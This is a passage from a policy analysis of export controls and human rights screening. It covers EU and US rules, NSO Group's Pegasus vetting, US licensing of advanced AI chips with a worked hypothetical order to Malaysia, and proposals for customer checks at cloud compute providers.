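The European Union's 2008 Common Position on arms exports is worded more strictly. Under its second criterion, a member state first assesses the recipient country's attitude to human rights. It must then refuse a license if there is a "clear risk" that the equipment "might" be used for internal repression, which includes torture, arbitrary detention and summary execution. According to the official user's guide, "might" lowers the burden of evidence, since officials need not show that the equipment will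 be used that way. Evidence that the proposed end user has already used similar equipment for repression counts directly toward a finding of clear risk. Findings of serious violations by the UN, the EU or the Council of Europe call for special caution.

The Common Position also forbids states to let commercial interests affect how they apply the criteria, so the seller's revenue cannot count toward B in the rule for weighing harm against benefit. But each national government decides for itself. If one member state refuses a sale, another must consult it before approving an essentially identical one within three years of the refusal, but may still approve it.

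In a British case over arms sales to Saudi Arabia for its war in Yemen, the courts required officials to consider the country's record but left them a great deal of freedom over what to conclude from it. Campaigners had challenged the sales under criteria that Britain had taken over from the EU. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal in London held that ministers had acted unlawfully because they had not tried to decide whether Saudi Arabia had broken humanitarian law in the past. A year later the government made that assessment, concluded that any violations were "isolated incidents", and resumed licensing. The High Court upheld the new decision in 2023.

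U.S. arms transfer policy has moved between two of these thresholds. The 2018 version prohibited a transfer if the government had actual knowledge that the arms would be used for atrocities. The 2023 version lowered the threshold to "more likely than not". GAO found that the change had not stopped any transfers. It seems to have had little effect, though it may have influenced some transfers without stopping them, since State Department officials told GAO that they prefer altering a request to denying it. The Trump administration restored the 2018 wording in March 2025.

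### Surveillance equipment and the US crime controls

Article 5 of the EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation added a catch-all rule for cyber-surveillance items, which can require a license even for items on no control list. Cyber-surveillance items are those specially designed for covert surveillance of people by collecting or analyzing data from information and telecommunication systems. An exporter needs a license for an unlisted item if a national authority tells the exporter that it may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights.

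The exporter must also notify the authority if its own checks make it aware of such an intended use, and the authority then decides whether to require a license. European Commission guidance from 2024 takes "aware" to mean positive knowledge, so the possibility of misuse is not enough, though a company may not avoid finding out. The seller does the first screening, one transaction at a time, and its own findings are the evidence. Unless the authority checks on both, a seller that investigates thoroughly therefore takes on more obligations than a careless one.

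The American counterpart is section 742.7 of the export regulations, which began as a rule for crime control items, such as police equipment. BIS reviews applications for these items case by case and generally favorably, unless there is civil disorder in the destination country or region or a risk that the items will be used to violate or abuse human rights. The rule does not qualify "risk" with an adjective, so on its face it sets the lowest threshold of these tests. The civil disorder exception fits the weak evidence that autocracies buy more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest.

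In October 2020 BIS extended this policy to items it controls for other reasons. Advanced AI chips, controlled since 2022, are therefore formally subject to human rights review as well as the chip rules' own tests of country and owner. BIS gave some firearms a separate policy in April 2024. It reversed this in October 2025, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Rescinds Previous Firearms Interim Final Rule* (2025). BIS can also put an organization on its Entity List, which means exporters need a license to send it the items specified in the listing. By July 2024 BIS had listed 103 organizations for human rights reasons.

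| Test | What officials assess | What blocks the supply | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leahy laws | A security force unit | Credible information of a past gross violation | US Secretary of State or Defense |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 6 | The transfer | Knowledge that the arms would be used for atrocities | Exporting state |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 7 | The transfer | "Overriding" risk of a serious violation | Exporting state |
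| EU Common Position, criterion 2 | The country, the end user and the equipment | "Clear risk" that it "might" serve repression | Each member state |
| EU Dual-Use Regulation, Article 5 | The transaction | Nothing automatically: possible repressive use triggers a license requirement | Each member state, with a duty on the exporter to report |
| US section 742.7 | The destination and the transaction | Civil disorder, or "a risk" of abuse | BIS, with other departments |

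### The 2024 proposal on foreign-security end users

In July 2024 BIS proposed to go further and regulate police and security services as a class. The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), defined a "foreign-security end user" as a governmental or other entity with authority to "arrest, detain, monitor, search, or use force" in its official duties. The definition covered bodies from national ministries to town police, as well as contractors that perform such functions. Its examples included jails, forensic laboratories and "analytic and data centers". A private company that uses AI to analyze camera footage for a police force could therefore have counted.

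BIS explained that it would not apply the term to civilian emergency medical, firefighting and search-and-rescue services. Where a country combines these services with the police in one department, officials would have reviewed each application case by case to avoid delaying lifesaving equipment. The exclusion appeared in the preamble, not the definition, so an exporter who read only the regulation would have missed it.

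The proposal would have required a license for anything on the Commerce Control List, the US list of controlled dual-use goods, if the exporter knew it was meant even partly for such a user in Country Group D:5 or E. Group D:5 covers arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, and Group E covers state sponsors of terrorism and countries under a unilateral US embargo. BIS expected the requirement to lead to fewer than 200 applications.

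BIS would have reviewed each application for an unacceptable risk of enabling human rights abuses, and a presumption of denial would have applied if it found one. That presumption would have added little, because officials would already have judged the risk unacceptable. In the chip rules, by contrast, a presumption of denial can apply because of a country or an owner, before anyone has examined the particular buyer.

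The same proposal would have added controls on facial recognition systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning. Systems that only check whether someone may unlock a phone, a car or an office would have been exempt. BIS had asked for public comment on such controls in 2020, and 11 of the 22 comments it received favored controls on end users and end uses over controls on listed items. Exporters argued that the technology was widely available, had many uses, and would soon make any list outdated.

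BIS took comments on the proposal until September 27, 2024, and does not appear to have adopted it. The introduction to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) lists no such rule among the notable developments from January 2025 to June 2026. This is weak evidence because the list is selective, but a license requirement for the police of every arms-embargoed country would have been hard to overlook.

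### NSO Group: screening a product with one purpose

Commercial spyware is about as easy a case for end-use screening as exists. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus, which secretly takes over a phone and gives its operator access to the phone's messages, location and microphone. These capabilities are known, so only the customer's intentions are in doubt. NSO sells only to government agencies, Israel's Ministry of Defense licenses the exports, and NSO can disconnect a customer afterward.

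In its first transparency report, in June 2021, NSO said it had 60 customers in 40 countries. Intelligence agencies made up 51% of them, law enforcement 38% and the military 11%. The company claimed it had turned down more than $300 million of business after human rights reviews and would not sell to about 55 countries. It also said it had disconnected five customers for misuse since 2016, losing over $100 million in revenue. In a later report, on 2022 and 2023, NSO said it had suspended or terminated six more customers.

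Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, scanned the internet for Pegasus servers and in 2018 reported suspected infections in 45 countries. A check of past conduct would have flagged at least six countries with significant Pegasus operations, because Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates already had a history of abusing spyware against civil society.

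In July 2021, less than three weeks after NSO's report, a group of news organizations published the Pegasus Project. The project began with a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers that the reporters believed NSO's customers had selected. NSO denied that it was a list of targets. Amnesty International's technicians examined 67 of the phones and found 23 infected and 14 with signs of an attempt, while tests on the other 30 were inconclusive. These results show that the list was connected to real attacks, but they can't be used to estimate how often customers misused Pegasus because the phones were not a random sample.

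The reporters linked the numbers to government clients in at least ten countries. If those were all among NSO's 40 customer countries, at least a quarter of its customer countries came under suspicion in one investigation.

Screeners who relied on countries' human rights scores would probably have approved both Poland and Spain as buyers of spyware. Poland was an EU democracy when its agencies began using Pegasus, and in 2024 its new government disclosed that they had targeted 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Some of these people may have been legitimate criminal suspects, but others were opposition politicians. In Spain, Citizen Lab found that 65 people connected with the Catalan independence movement had been targeted with spyware, most of them with Pegasus.

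The best evidence about NSO's own conduct comes from a lawsuit WhatsApp filed in 2019 over an attack on about 1,400 of its users' devices. Court papers unsealed in 2024 showed that NSO had cut off ten customers for abuse, twice as many as it had reported in 2021. They also indicated that customers did little more than enter a phone number and NSO's system did the rest, which is hard to reconcile with the company's insistence that only its customers operated Pegasus.

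A federal judge in California held NSO liable in December 2024. A jury then awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025 the judge reduced the punitive damages to about $4 million and ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. The case concerned hacking, so the court did not rule on whether NSO's vetting was adequate. The figure of ten is a minimum, since it includes only abuse that NSO found or accepted.

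The state license added less protection than it might seem. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Israel's Defense Ministry had declined to renew the Saudi license because of abuses, and that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office had the decision reversed after a call from the Saudi crown prince. The Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported in November 2021 that Israel had cut the list of countries eligible for its cyber exports from 102 to 37, weeks after the US Commerce Department put NSO on the Entity List. In both the Israeli and the Leahy cases, officials knew about a record of abuse but risked losing a close partner's goodwill if they acted on it.

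Even if Pegasus had been an American product, the 2024 American proposal would not have covered the six countries that Citizen Lab singled out, because none of them is in Country Group D:5 or E. Embargo lists reflect a government's foreign relations as well as its conduct, and they usually omit friendly states with poor human rights records.

### What carries over to AI

The 2024 proposal's definition by function is the most useful part to borrow. A cloud provider or model developer could ask whether a customer, or anyone it works for, has power to arrest, detain, monitor or search. Changing the company's name would not change the answer, and the question would also identify an analytics contractor that a search for "ministry" or "police" in the customer's name would miss. The Leahy practice of vetting units also suits rented compute and closed models, because a provider can open an account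 for a government's health ministry and refuse one to its interior ministry.

Chips sold in bulk to a state data center are closer to the untraceable aid that goes to Egypt or Ukraine. The supplier cannot know which agency will use them, and must rely on a list of barred users and the government's promise to respect it. The United States adopted much the same arrangement in January 2026, when it began requiring Chinese importers to check their own remote users. The Leahy audits suggest that such promises can fail when nobody monitors the use and reviews take years.

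A provider could also copy the Leahy laws' rule for restoring eligibility. A barred unit becomes eligible again when its government deals with the offenders, which gives officials better evidence to look for than a new assurance. The EU's exclusion of commercial interests from the assessment is also worth copying, though a company would find it hard to apply to itself.

The controls on equipment are harder to apply to AI. Article 5 covers items "specially designed" for covert surveillance, and the proposed facial recognition controls had a similar limit. An AI chip is not specially designed for surveillance, and neither is a language model that can summarize both intercepted messages and insurance claims. The EU's second criterion does cover dual-use goods on the EU control list when there are serious grounds to believe that armed or internal security forces will use them. But its most persuasive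 evidence, that the buyer has used similar equipment for repression, means little for a processor, because almost every government already uses similar processors for routine work such as payroll.

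## Licensing AI chips by country, owner and end use

American chip licensing requires an exporter to find out very little about what the buyer has done with similar equipment. The exporter has to know how fast the chip is, where it is going and who owns the company receiving it, and can get most of that from a datasheet and a company registry. A buyer's past conduct matters mainly if it has already put the buyer on a restricted-party list.

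In a hypothetical order from December 2026, a data center company in Johor, Malaysia, asks an American manufacturer for 50 servers, each with eight Nvidia B300 chips. At 54,000 TPP each, the 400 chips total 21.6 million TPP. The company says it rents computing power to local businesses.

### One order through the system

The manufacturer starts by classifying the goods. Since October 2022 the Commerce Control List has listed advanced AI chips under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) explained. The letter "a" after the number marks the most powerful chips, and "b" marks a band below them. A chip falls under "a" if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. BIS added the density test in 2023 so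 that buyers could not get around the limit by using more small chips. The B300's TPP is more than eleven times the 4,800 threshold, and a server gets the same letter as its chips, so these servers are 4A090.a items.

Some machines that contain such chips already had their own entry, for example because of their encryption. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) treats them the same way.

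The destination then decides whether the order needs a license and how BIS will approach the application. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and The National Law Review describe the policies in force since November 19, 2026:

| Destination | License needed? | How BIS reviews the application |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and the rest of Group D:5 | Yes | Presumption of denial, with case-by-case review for some slower chips going to China or Macau |
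| Groups D:1 and D:4 (older lists based on national security and missile concerns) | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, except for approved recipients | Presumption of approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient has a US headquarters or parent | Case by case |
| Elsewhere | Not because of the destination | |

So the Johor order needs a license. A month earlier it would have needed none, as long as no Chinese company stood behind it.

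The buyer's ownership can override the chips' destination. If the Malaysian company's ultimate parent is Chinese, BIS will presume against the application, and it would do the same if the data center were in Norway. This ownership test dates from November 17, 2023, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the test, for the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide license requirement. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements, and exporters began to doubt that the ownership test still applied. BIS issued the guidance to resolve this doubt, and first confirmed in writing on May 31, 2026 that the test was still in force.

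A registry does not show on whose behalf a company is buying. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS holds that the ownership test covers chips bought "for" a Chinese company, so it applies if such a company is the real purchaser or will use more than half of the computing power remotely. BIS says the rule has always meant this, and it has advised companies that read it more narrowly and broke it to report themselves.

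The manufacturer also checks every party to the sale against BIS's lists, chiefly the Entity List. A search by name will miss a listed company's subsidiary if it has a different name. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which treated any company at least half owned by listed companies as listed too. BIS suspended the rule six weeks later and has since extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no reason for the extension, but Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects it to a trade truce in which Beijing suspended its own restrictions on rare earth exports.

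For AI chips, this gap is narrower than it looks because subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies fail the ownership test anyway, but it remains open for subsidiaries of listed companies from places such as Singapore.

Sellers that get this step wrong can face large penalties. Applied Materials sent chipmaking machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly, and from there to a listed company in China. In February 2026 it agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum of twice the goods' value, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). Bosch sold Huawei and its listed affiliates about $72 million of sensors and automotive software, reported itself, and agreed to a penalty of half that amount. The sensors go into phones and cars, and Bosch's sales were illegal only because of who the buyers were.

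Certain end uses require a license wherever the chips are going. These include nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons; military use in China and several other countries; and, since November 2026, data centers that rent more than 12 million TPP to companies from D:5 countries. The Johor order is large enough to support rentals on that scale.

### What the exporter has to know

Several of these tests, including those on end use, depend on what the manufacturer knows. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" under the export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS can infer that awareness from an exporter's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of facts. If a sales manager tells staff to stop asking why the Malaysian buyer's invoices go to an address in Shenzhen,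 the company has knowledge in the legal sense.

This standard is lower than the positive knowledge that European Commission guidance requires before an exporter must report possible repressive use of surveillance equipment, but a country's record will usually not be enough to meet it. In the illustration of 1,000 buyers, a bad record raised the probability of misuse from 20% to 57%, which is more likely than not but hardly a "high probability". An exporter could therefore know a government's full record without having the required knowledge of a prohibited use, so the license requirement for the country has to cover such cases.

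BIS publishes a list of red flags that should make an exporter stop and ask. Some are decades old:

- the customer will not say what the goods are for;
- the customer offers cash for something that buyers normally finance;
- the customer turns down installation and training;
- the delivery address belongs to a freight forwarder.

In May 2025 BIS added red flags for AI chips and recommended checks on buyers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. One red flag is a data center that cannot show it has the power and cooling to run what it is ordering. This is a good test because it is hard to fake. Fifty B300 servers draw roughly 700 kilowatts before cooling, so a buyer with an ordinary office power connection must be planning to run them elsewhere or sell them.

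If there are no red flags, an exporter may generally rely on what the customer says. If a red flag appears, the exporter must resolve it, apply for a license, or drop the sale. The November 2026 rule is stricter with data centers. A supplier must obtain information about how the data center checks its own customers, and if the data center refuses to provide it, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

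### The application

The Johor order needs a license regardless of what the manufacturer knows, so the manufacturer applies to BIS. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can also review the application, under an executive order that gives the government 90 days to resolve it. BIS may approve the application, approve it with conditions, return it without a decision, or deny it. The applicant has 20 days to respond before a denial becomes final.

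BIS will probably deny a license to a buyer with a Chinese parent company. If the parent is Malaysian, BIS weighs three things, according to The National Law Review: the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well Malaysia's export controls work, and how well Malaysia cooperates with BIS on enforcement. Because the last two depend on the Malaysian government, a buyer with a spotless record could be denied chips over a weak customs service that it can do little to improve. By early December the requirement had been in force for just over two weeks, so it is too early to tell how strictly BIS will apply it.

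### How the rules got here

The controls of October 2022 applied mainly to China. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". The original threshold counted both a chip's speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for China that exchanged data more slowly.

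A year later BIS dropped the data exchange criterion, which closed that route. It also extended the license requirement to more than 40 destinations and introduced the ownership test, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes. Most of the added destinations were not targets themselves, and BIS said it would presume approval of their applications. The license requirement let BIS check each order for signs that the chips would end up in China.

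Reviewing every order is slow. Since 2007, BIS's Validated End User program had let suppliers ship to a company without individual licenses once BIS had vetted it. In the fall of 2024, BIS created a similar program for foreign data centers, the Data Center Validated End User program. Applicants had to disclose their owners, customers and security measures and accept inspections. The program based approval on the buyer's own merits more than any earlier chip rule had.

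In January 2025, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy fairly freely, arms-embargoed countries could buy almost nothing, and most of the world would have had national ceilings. The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models. It exempted small orders up to a limit that, WilmerHale notes, was more than twice the 12 million TPP at which the new data center control begins.

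Companies were due to start complying in May 2025. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. During that time, the regulations still contained a worldwide license requirement, and exporters had to consult BIS's announcements to learn which parts of it BIS would enforce. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, removing the tiers, the control on model weights and the data center program. The general Validated End User program remains.

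That general program had already shrunk in August 2025, when BIS withdrew the status from foreign-owned chip factories in China. BIS said it would license what the factories needed to keep operating, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade.

### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200. The implementing rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The chips must also already be on sale in the United States. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, below the limit. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limit just above it. Nvidia's B200, at 36,000, exceeds the limit.

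To qualify, the applicant has to:

1. report how many units it has shipped to customers in the United States, and the chip's specifications;
2. show that the exports will not delay American orders or use up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users;
3. show that the total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau is no more than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States;
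4. confirm that the chips are not for a military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use or user, that no listed party is involved, and that no listed, military or military-intelligence party will have remote access;
5. obtain a description of the Chinese recipient's own KYC procedures for keeping such parties from using the chips remotely, and give it to BIS;
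6. name any intended cloud customers that are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or have a headquarters or ultimate parent there;
7. verify, if the recipient rents out computing power, that it and its cloud customers will respect the fourth condition, will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission, and will not give barred parties remote access to algorithms trained on them;
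8. describe the physical security at the recipient's site;
9. have an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States test samples from every shipment on American soil.

Four of the nine conditions (the first three and the last) protect American customers or verify the product. The other five concern the buyer, and the evidence for them comes mostly from the buyer. The applicant needs only a description of the KYC procedures, for example, and does not have to test whether they work. BIS promises to check the certifications "routinely", by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. Checking them inside China would be difficult without the Chinese government's cooperation, and BIS was already complaining in 2022 about governments that did not cooperate.

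The conditions cover one kind of repressive user. BIS's definition of a military end user includes national police, so the fourth condition should exclude China's Ministry of Public Security. It is much less clear that the condition would exclude a cloud company that analyzes camera footage for a city government.

The 50% limit is looser than it sounds because it counts everything shipped in the United States since the product's launch. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China, totaling 7.9 billion TPP. That is about 660 times the amount a data center abroad can rent to Chinese companies before it needs a license.

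The rule applies only to exports from the United States. If a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary had ordered the same H200s in January, BIS would still have presumed that it should deny the license. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting the chips in China, where the United States has the least control over them, than in Malaysia. The November rule may have changed this. According to A&O Shearman's summary, it extends case-by-case review to companies headquartered in China or Macau, but Katten's summary mentions only chips destined for those places.

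The number of chips BIS has licensed since January is hard to establish. Export control law keeps individual applications confidential, and BIS's announcements through mid-November 2026 include no H200 approvals. BIS expected the rule to bring in about 100 more applications a year, but that forecast does not show how many it has approved. Public information comes mainly from the companies. In February 2026, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the US government had approved small amounts of the H200 for Chinese customers. Nvidia had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. A license only permits a sale, so even a full list of approvals would not show how many H200s are running in China.

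### Five countries added for diversion

Until November 2026 an exporter could send AI chips to Malaysia or Singapore without a license if no D:5 company was involved. The November rule ended this for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of their diversion risk. WilmerHale notes that the requirement depends only on the destination, so a Brazilian hospital that wants one controlled server needs a license just as a reseller does.

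The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. BIS also plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month. The reports identify the parties and their parents, the product, quantity and TPP, the destination and any additional end users. Microsoft could therefore fill a data center in Johor without a license, while a neighboring company without an American headquarters or parent waited for BIS to assess Malaysia's customs service. BIS is in effect using American ownership as a substitute for screening. This has some justification, since American prosecutors can reach an American parent, which has a great deal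 to lose. But American ownership does not restrict whom the data center rents to, and the exemption does not extend to the separate control on large rentals to Chinese companies.

The November rule did not create a new license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, although the law firm Holland & Knight lists the country with the five as if it did. Chips sent there have needed a license since November 2023, because the UAE was then in Group D:4. In July 2026 BIS moved the country from D:4 to A:5, a group of favored partners. That alone would have ended the requirement, but the rule that made the change, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), kept it for everyone except approved recipients. Those are the UAE's government agencies, eight American companies and, until April 2027, the Emirati companies G42 and Core42. Another law firm, A&O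 Shearman, describes the November provision as applying only where the July rule already required a license.

The legal basis did change. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) points out that the July rule amended the regulation only for the "b" chips. For the more powerful "a" chips, BIS only stated in the preamble that it would keep enforcing the worldwide license requirement in the UAE. When BIS abolished that requirement in November, it had to name the UAE to keep requiring a license there, which probably explains why the UAE looks like an addition.

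### The lists beside a human rights index

Freedom House, a Washington nonprofit, scores countries each year from 0 to 100 for political rights and civil liberties and rates them Free, Partly Free or Not Free. The score also covers elections, so it measures more than repression. The US government has long provided most of Freedom House's funding, so its low scores for American partners are hard to attribute to hostility toward the United States. The table compares the ratings in the 2025 edition, which covers 2024, with the license treatment of each country group. It uses Mondaq's 2023 list of members for Groups D:1 and D:4, except for the UAE.

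| License treatment | Rated Not Free | Rated Partly Free or Free |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of denial (Group D:5) | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and nearly all the rest | Lebanon |
| Presumption of approval (Groups D:1 and D:4, and the UAE) | Turkmenistan, Tajikistan, Azerbaijan, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Vietnam, the UAE | Mongolia |
| Case by case (the five countries) | Thailand | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore |
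| No license because of destination | Equatorial Guinea, Rwanda, Ethiopia | Most democracies |

Low Freedom House ratings are common among the 24 countries in D:5, but the list leaves out many others that are just as repressive. Turkmenistan, Tajikistan, Azerbaijan, Saudi Arabia and Equatorial Guinea all scored below 10, as China did. Exports to the first four need a license that BIS presumes it will grant, and exports to Equatorial Guinea need none. Brazil, which Freedom House rates as Free, faces a stricter review than Turkmenistan, which has one of the lowest scores in the world. This may make sense for preventing diversion, because Brazil has a large data center industry and Turkmenistan has hardly any, but it would be absurd as a judgment on how governments treat people.

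D:5 also changes for reasons that have little to do with repression. Mondaq's 2023 list included Cyprus, a democracy in the European Union, because of an old American arms embargo on the divided island. Katten's November 2026 list drops Cyprus and adds Nicaragua.

Critics therefore have good grounds for calling the lists politically selective, and Chinese officials have long accused Washington of using export controls that way. The UAE is probably the critics' best example. In July BIS justified the country's new status by its defense partnership, its trade and investment, and its help in the war against Iran. BIS also credited the UAE with effective export controls but said nothing about how it treats its own people. The UAE's Ministry of Defense and other government agencies can now receive advanced chips without a license, although Citizen Lab in 2018 had listed the country among those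 with a history of using spyware against civil society. The same rule made those agencies eligible to receive many crime control items without a license.

The usual reply is that the chip controls were never meant as a judgment on human rights. They are classed as "regional stability" controls, and BIS justified them in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by citing the threat from China's military modernization. BIS described the chips as "critical for military advantage". On this view, it makes sense to treat Turkmenistan and the UAE more leniently than China, because Turkmenistan is not building frontier AI models and the UAE is an ally.

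The reply works well for China and Russia, and for the five countries if chips do leak through them. It doesn't explain why the Central African Republic and Haiti face a presumption of denial, since neither is a military rival in AI. They face it because BIS reused an existing arms embargo list. Repression also played at least some part in the original case for the controls, since KPMG's summary of the first chip rule mentioned the surveillance of minorities.

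A seller worried about repression can't assume that anyone has looked into the risk just because BIS granted a license or didn't require one. BIS can refuse chips to a Turkmen ministry under the human rights review in section 742.7, but its own policy presumes approval. A ministry in Equatorial Guinea can usually buy the same chips without a license, so BIS has no application to review.

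## Customer checks at data centers and cloud providers

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an advanced AI chip could usually rent time on one. The gap goes back to a letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009), which told a company asking about cloud computing that export rules did not cover the service and that a provider had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. An American provider still needed a license if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere.

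BIS rules barred nationals of Iran, Cuba and three other countries from using certain exported computers, even over a network. The company argued that a cloud spreads jobs over whichever machines are free, so nobody can tell which machine served which user, and BIS agreed that the ban did not apply in that situation. BIS reaffirmed its general position in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

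The letter mattered little for AI until the chip controls of 2022 and 2023 made renting the main lawful way for Chinese companies to use the restricted chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then regularly ranked among the top ten importers of American AI chips, well above what the size of their economies would suggest. Import figures don't show which chips served Chinese customers over a network and which were smuggled into China, but there were probably some of each.

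In May 2025 BIS warned suppliers, without changing the rule, to treat it as a red flag if a data center trained AI models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, since the models might be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A foreign company that trained such a model could end up on the Entity List, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

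### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim had proposed a fuller remedy in 2023. Their KYC scheme would require American compute providers, mostly cloud companies, to check only customers whose total use passes a threshold. They suggested initially setting the threshold at about the number of operations used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models had used that much compute. The government would lower the threshold if developers learned to train dangerous models with less compute, and raise it if society became better at handling them.

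The provider would track each customer's running total through its billing records, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few surprises, because anyone who wants thousands of chips has to reserve them and negotiate with a sales team. They also expected most customers to be far below or far above the threshold.

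The check is modeled on what American banks do under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. The provider collects the customer's company registration papers, the names of its directors, and the identity of every beneficial owner, meaning a person who controls the company or holds at least 25% of it. It checks these against government registries. It also asks in general terms what the compute is for, and who else will use it if the customer sublets. Afterward it watches for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose, such as training by a customer who said it would only run a finished model.

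The scheme separates customers whom the provider must report to the government from customers whom it must refuse:

| What the provider finds | What would follow |
|---|---|
| The customer is on the Entity List | A report, and refusal above the threshold unless BIS grants a license |
| Owners, directors or data traffic strongly tie the customer to a country of concern | A report |
| The source of the customer's money is unclear | A report, and possibly loss of access if the customer won't explain |
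| The customer comes from a country on the international money-laundering blacklist (North Korea, Iran and Myanmar in August 2023) | A report |
| The customer wants far more compute than leading models need | A report |

The refusals would require a change to BIS's rules, which Egan and Heim also recommended. As in chip licensing, past conduct counts mainly if a government has already put the customer on a list. An interior ministry with a long record of torture could rent a large cluster without triggering a report if it had clear funding, no ties to a country of concern and ordinary goals.

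Egan and Heim also drew lessons from the failures of bank reporting. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers broke larger sums into smaller ones. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime. Egan and Heim therefore wanted substantial fines from the start, rewards for whistleblowers, and a way for cloud companies to spot a customer who splits one project among several providers.

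### Refusing companies instead of countries

In December 2023, when BIS asked for public comment on cloud access, Egan and Heim, who was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organization, applied the scheme to export controls. Their comment, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), advised against cutting off whole countries. Above 10^26 operations, providers would run the full check and refuse only companies of concern, such as those on the Entity List. Other Chinese customers would keep their access, and the government would see what they were using.

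Their main reason was that a provider can end access at any time, so the United States loses little by waiting to restrict it. They also argued that the government would get early warning of danger, because American developers would build the next generation of models first and would have to share their safety test results with it under President Biden's October 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the second reason no longer holds. Without a guarantee of early warning, the government has more reason to restrict access in advance.

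For rentals below the threshold, Heim and Egan wanted providers to report every six months how much compute they had contracted to each region. A jump in small Chinese rentals might mean that customers were splitting large orders to stay under the threshold, or that Chinese developers were sending small jobs abroad to free their own chips for training. Rival providers could also compare lists of customers close to the threshold using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that shows two companies only the names they have in common.

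### The 2024 proposal and the Remote Access Security Act

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed rules for identifying cloud customers, based on two presidential orders. Trump's order of January 2021 responded to foreign hackers who rented American servers to launch attacks. It told Commerce to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. Biden's 2023 order told Commerce to also cover foreign resellers of American cloud services and to require reports on foreigners who train large AI models.

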